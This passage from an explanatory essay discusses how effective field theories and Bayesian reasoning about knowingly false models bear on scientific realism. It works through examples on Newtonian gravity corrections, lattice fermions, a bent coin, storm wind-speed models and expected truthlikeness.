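The coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on are unknown numbers, which we assume are not far from 1, and r₀ is a short distance. We have to find their values by experiment. From general relativity we know that r₀ is 2Gm/c², where c is the speed of light. For a mass like the Sun's, this is about 3 km. The table gives the size of the first two corrections when the coefficients are 1.

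| Distance from the mass | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million km (the Earth's distance from the Sun) | 0.00000002 | 0.0000000000000004 |
| 300 km | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 30 km | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 km | 1 | 1 |

(The last three rows apply only to a body much denser than the Sun, which has a radius of about 700,000 km.)

At the Earth's distance we can ignore nearly all the corrections. At 3 km they are all equally large, so we would need infinitely many measurements to make a prediction. Newton's original formula doesn't contain the distance r₀, but physicists who had never heard of general relativity could estimate r₀ from small errors in Newton's law at larger distances. They would then expect the theory to fail near r₀ before anyone had tested it there.

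Quantum field theories, including quantum electrodynamics and the rest of the Standard Model, also have limits of this kind. Physicists calculate their predictions by adding up contributions from events at all distances, and the contributions from very short distances can make the total infinite. Physicists therefore introduce a cut-off, a distance below which they do not trust the theory. Rivat writes in a 2018 abstract of the same paper that many physicists now think they should formulate both the Standard Model and general relativity as effective theories.

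This makes the contradiction between general relativity and quantum theory less serious. In the effective version of general relativity, physicists treat small changes in curvature as a quantum field, so a particle in a superposition of two places produces a superposition of two slightly different curvatures. They can calculate how quantum effects alter the force of gravity, and at a distance of 1 mm the change is less than 1 part in 10⁶³. The calculation becomes useless near the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Nobody knows what happens at such tiny distances, so the remaining problem is incompleteness. Nobody has observed a superposition of curvatures, though, and the experiment with two small masses is an attempt to find indirect evidence of one.

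### Deciding now what will last

Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, argues that effective theories make "approximately true" more precise. On this view, we should believe what they imply about the distances at which they are reliable and suspend belief about shorter ones. Many philosophers had instead asked what the world would be like if a theory were true at every distance. Williams finds this odd, because they look for the theory's deepest truths at distances where they know it fails.

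Effective theories also help realists meet Kyle Stanford's demand that they identify the trustworthy parts of a theory before its successor arrives. Physicists use a set of methods called the renormalisation group to calculate how a theory changes when they move the cut-off. A feature that depends on where they put the cut-off or how they introduce it is probably an artefact of the mathematics.

Williams gives an example involving fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons and quarks. To do certain calculations, physicists replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points separated by a distance a. If they do this in the most obvious way for a single kind of fermion in four dimensions, the equations describe 16 kinds. A realist who believed everything in the equations would have to believe in 15 extra kinds of particle. Better methods separate the real fermion from these "mirror"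 fermions:

grid theory = ordinary theory + aᵖ × (mirror fermions)

Here p is a positive number, so the mirror term shrinks as the grid gets finer. It also takes a different form for each way of setting up the grid, while the ordinary theory stays the same. Williams compares this stability with the agreement between Perrin's independent estimates for molecules. The philosopher James Fraser defends a similar view. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) quotes him as saying that the renormalisation group identifies properties that "will be embedded within future theories, in one way or another".

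This is a better answer to Stanford than waiting to see what survives, because physicists can do the calculation today. It also helps solve Hall's puzzle. The shape of a methane molecule depends on physics at distances of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, and almost any change in the physics near the Planck length would leave that shape the same.

### What the limits leave open

However, Newton's law also shows how little may survive. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the corrections to the law are tiny, yet physicists now think that the Earth moves through curved spacetime, not that the Sun pulls on it with a force acting across empty space. Users of the effective version of Newton's theory would have known where its predictions would fail, but not that they were wrong about what gravity is. A realist can say that Newton's theory was approximately right about accelerations, but van Fraassen could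 accept that too, because it is a claim about the motions of visible bodies.

The philosopher Laura Ruetsche has raised a related worry about the renormalisation group. Physicists can use it to show that many theories with different physics at short distances agree at long distances, but only for the set of theories they have considered, which may not include the true one. This is Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives. A realist can correctly reply that any successor will have to agree with the measurements physicists have already made, but this guarantees that the successor will share the old theory's successful predictions, not its account of unobservables.

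Rivat asks what an effective realist should believe in. Physicists usually describe a quantum field as having a value at every point of space, however close together the points are. But the effective theory is reliable only above some shortest distance, so it gives us no reason to believe in values at points closer together than that. Rivat concludes that the description of a continuous field is not even approximately accurate. A field on a grid with 1,000 points differs from one with 8,000 points by a finite number of values, but a continuous field differs from both by infinitely many.

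Counting values may not be the best way to judge similarity, though. A continuous field and a field on a fine grid can behave almost identically at every distance we can test. Rivat recognises that continuous fields seem to be the best candidates for belief if we add that they resemble the world only over large distances. Particles, grids and correlations between measurements all have their own problems. More radically, he suggests that realists should call a description approximately true at certain scales, instead of approximately true without qualification.

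In *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* (2025), Rivat applies a similar test to whether a theory's terms refer to anything real. We ask whether we could specify a term's supposed referent within the range where the theory predicts accurately. We can use this test while scientists still accept the theory, whereas Laudan could call "phlogiston" a failed term only in hindsight.

These limits make realism less attractive. A realist who accepts them can still believe in molecules and in the behaviour of electrons at tested energies, but cannot say what electrons are ultimately like or whether spacetime is continuous. Rivat and Grinbaum similarly conclude that effective theories are a good basis for asking what exists in the domains we can now reach, but that these theories give no convincing reason to take a particular view on more speculative questions.

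### Evidence for hypotheses that everyone knows are false

If we are almost certain that all our fundamental theories are strictly false, what can their success confirm? Statisticians often face a similar question, because they calculate probabilities for hypotheses they know are false.

Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, gives the example of linguists who use Bayes's theorem to find the most probable family tree for a group of languages. The trees assume that languages split in an instant and never influence each other again. The linguists know this is false, so every tree should have probability zero, yet they assign higher probabilities to some trees than to others. This raises the question of what these probabilities mean.

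A false assumption in a calculation does not always create this problem. Suppose we weigh a cup of water and assume that the scale's errors follow a perfect bell curve. They don't, but "the cup weighs 200 grams, to the nearest gram" can still be true. A realist might hope that statements about an electron's mass can likewise be true even if other parts of the theory are mistaken. But this assumes that electrons exist, whereas nobody doubts that the cup exists.

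Vassend thinks the obvious solution, assigning a probability to a hypothesis being approximately true, fits Bayes's theorem badly. The liquid-drop and shell models of the nucleus contradict each other but both predict well, so we might think each is 70% likely to be approximately true. These probabilities can add up to 140% because both models could be approximately true at once. But to apply Bayes's theorem, we have to calculate the total probability of the evidence by adding up mutually exclusive cases, and these two overlap.

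We could instead distinguish four cases, in which both models are approximately true, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. With ten models there would be 1,024 cases. We would also need the probability of the evidence in each case, which no model gives us. The shell model implies definite predictions if it is exactly right, but the claim that it is roughly right does not. We can still ask, as philosophers usually do, whether a single theory is approximately true. That leaves only two cases, but the realist's figure of 0.95 for P(S | T) has to be a judgement, because we cannot derive it from the theory.

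### Which of two false models is closer?

Vassend proposes that the probability of a hypothesis should mean the probability that it is closer to the truth than the other hypotheses under consideration. If there are no ties, exactly one hypothesis in a set is closest to the truth, so these probabilities add up to 1 even if every hypothesis is false.

For example, suppose we know that a bent coin's chance of landing heads is neither exactly 50% nor exactly 60%. Model A says 50% and model B says 60%, and before tossing the coin we think each is equally likely to be closer to the truth. We then get 57 heads in 100 tosses. The likelihood ratio in favour of B is

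(0.6/0.5)⁵⁷ × (0.4/0.5)⁴³ ≈ 2.2

so B's probability rises from 50% to about 69%. If we get 570 heads in 1,000 tosses, it rises to more than 99.9%. Both models are certainly false, but the evidence has still favoured one of them.

B is closer to the truth if the real chance of heads is above 55%. If we begin by treating every chance between 45% and 65% as equally likely, then after 570 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability that the real chance is above 55% is only about 90%. The first calculation gives a higher figure because it uses the probability of getting 570 heads if the chance is exactly 60%, rather than merely closer to 60% than to 50%. So even when we compare only two false models, we can become far too confident about which is closer to the truth if we use their own likelihoods.

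Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, interprets such probabilities in a way that better fits the first calculation. On this view, we suppose that one of the models is correct, although we may know that none is, and ask how probable each would then be. If the chance of heads had to be either 50% or 60%, we should be more than 99.9% confident in 60%. In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), Vassend argues that the two interpretations are equivalent, but his argument depends on assuming that we should imagine the possible world most like ours in which one of the models is true. Sprenger does not think we need to pick out the most similar world, and without this step the two interpretations give different answers for the coin.

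Sprenger's interpretation is less useful to the realist. We can know that a theory would probably be true if some theory in a certain group were true, without knowing anything about how close the first theory is to the truth.

### Closeness depends on what we measure

Comparative closeness also requires a way of measuring distance from the truth, and different measures can give different winners. Vassend's example in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* is about predicting the highest wind speed in a storm from the air pressure. Suppose two false models make these predictions for three storms, in metres per second:

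| | Storm 1 | Storm 2 | Storm 3 | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 30 | 40 | 60 | | |
| Model A | 33 | 43 | 63 | 3 | 3 |
| Model B | 30 | 40 | 52 | 2.7 | 8 |

Model B is closer to the truth when measured by average error, but model A is closer when measured by largest error, so an engineer designing a building to survive every storm should prefer A. Vassend accepts that the probability of a hypothesis therefore depends partly on our purposes. This dependence is reasonable in engineering but awkward for a realist, who wanted to know how things are regardless of our purposes.

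In both examples we also compared only the theories' predictions. A realist wants to know which theory is closer to the truth about unobservables, and that may not be the one that predicts better. If Drude had corrected only one of his two mistakes, his theory would have been closer to the truth, but its predictions would have been less accurate.

The available theory that is closest to the truth can still be far from it, as the wave theory of light was in Brewster's day. Realists who fall back on claiming only that some theories are closer to the truth than others can therefore say that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably closer than Newton's, but not that it is close.

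### Estimating how close a theory is

Ilkka Niiniluoto, who has worked on closeness to the truth since the 1970s, thinks we can estimate how close a theory is as well as rank it. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, says that Vassend's idea is basically correct but that the technical details need correcting. He recommends the methods in his own book *Truthlikeness* (1987). One of them is to calculate a theory's expected truthlikeness. We list the possible truths C₁, C₂ and so on, work out how close the theory H would be to each, and take an average weighted by their probabilities:

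expected truthlikeness of H = P(C₁ | E) × closeness of H to C₁ + P(C₂ | E) × closeness of H to C₂ + ...

Suppose the evidence about the coin leaves three possibilities for its real chance of heads: 52% with probability 0.2, 56% with probability 0.5 and 59% with probability 0.3. Model A, with a predicted chance of 50%, would be wrong by 2, 6 or 9 percentage points, so its expected error is 6.1 points. Model B, with a predicted chance of 60%, would be wrong by 8, 4 or 1 points, so its expected error is 3.9. If we define closeness to the truth as 1 minus the error, the expected truthlikeness is 0.939 for A and 0.961 for B. Neither model has any chance of being true, but we can estimate how far off each one is.

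Expected truthlikeness is more useful to a realist than a ranking, because it can be low even for the best theory we have. Two contradictory theories can also both score highly. But calculating it requires probabilities for a list of possibilities that includes the truth. We can list every possible chance of heads for a coin, but the list for gravity would have to include theories that nobody has thought of, and we would have to say how far general relativity is from each of them. The expected truthlikeness of what general relativity implies about curved spacetime will be low for an antirealist who gives most of the probability to theories with nothing like curved spacetime, and high for a realist who gives most of it to theories that keep something like it.
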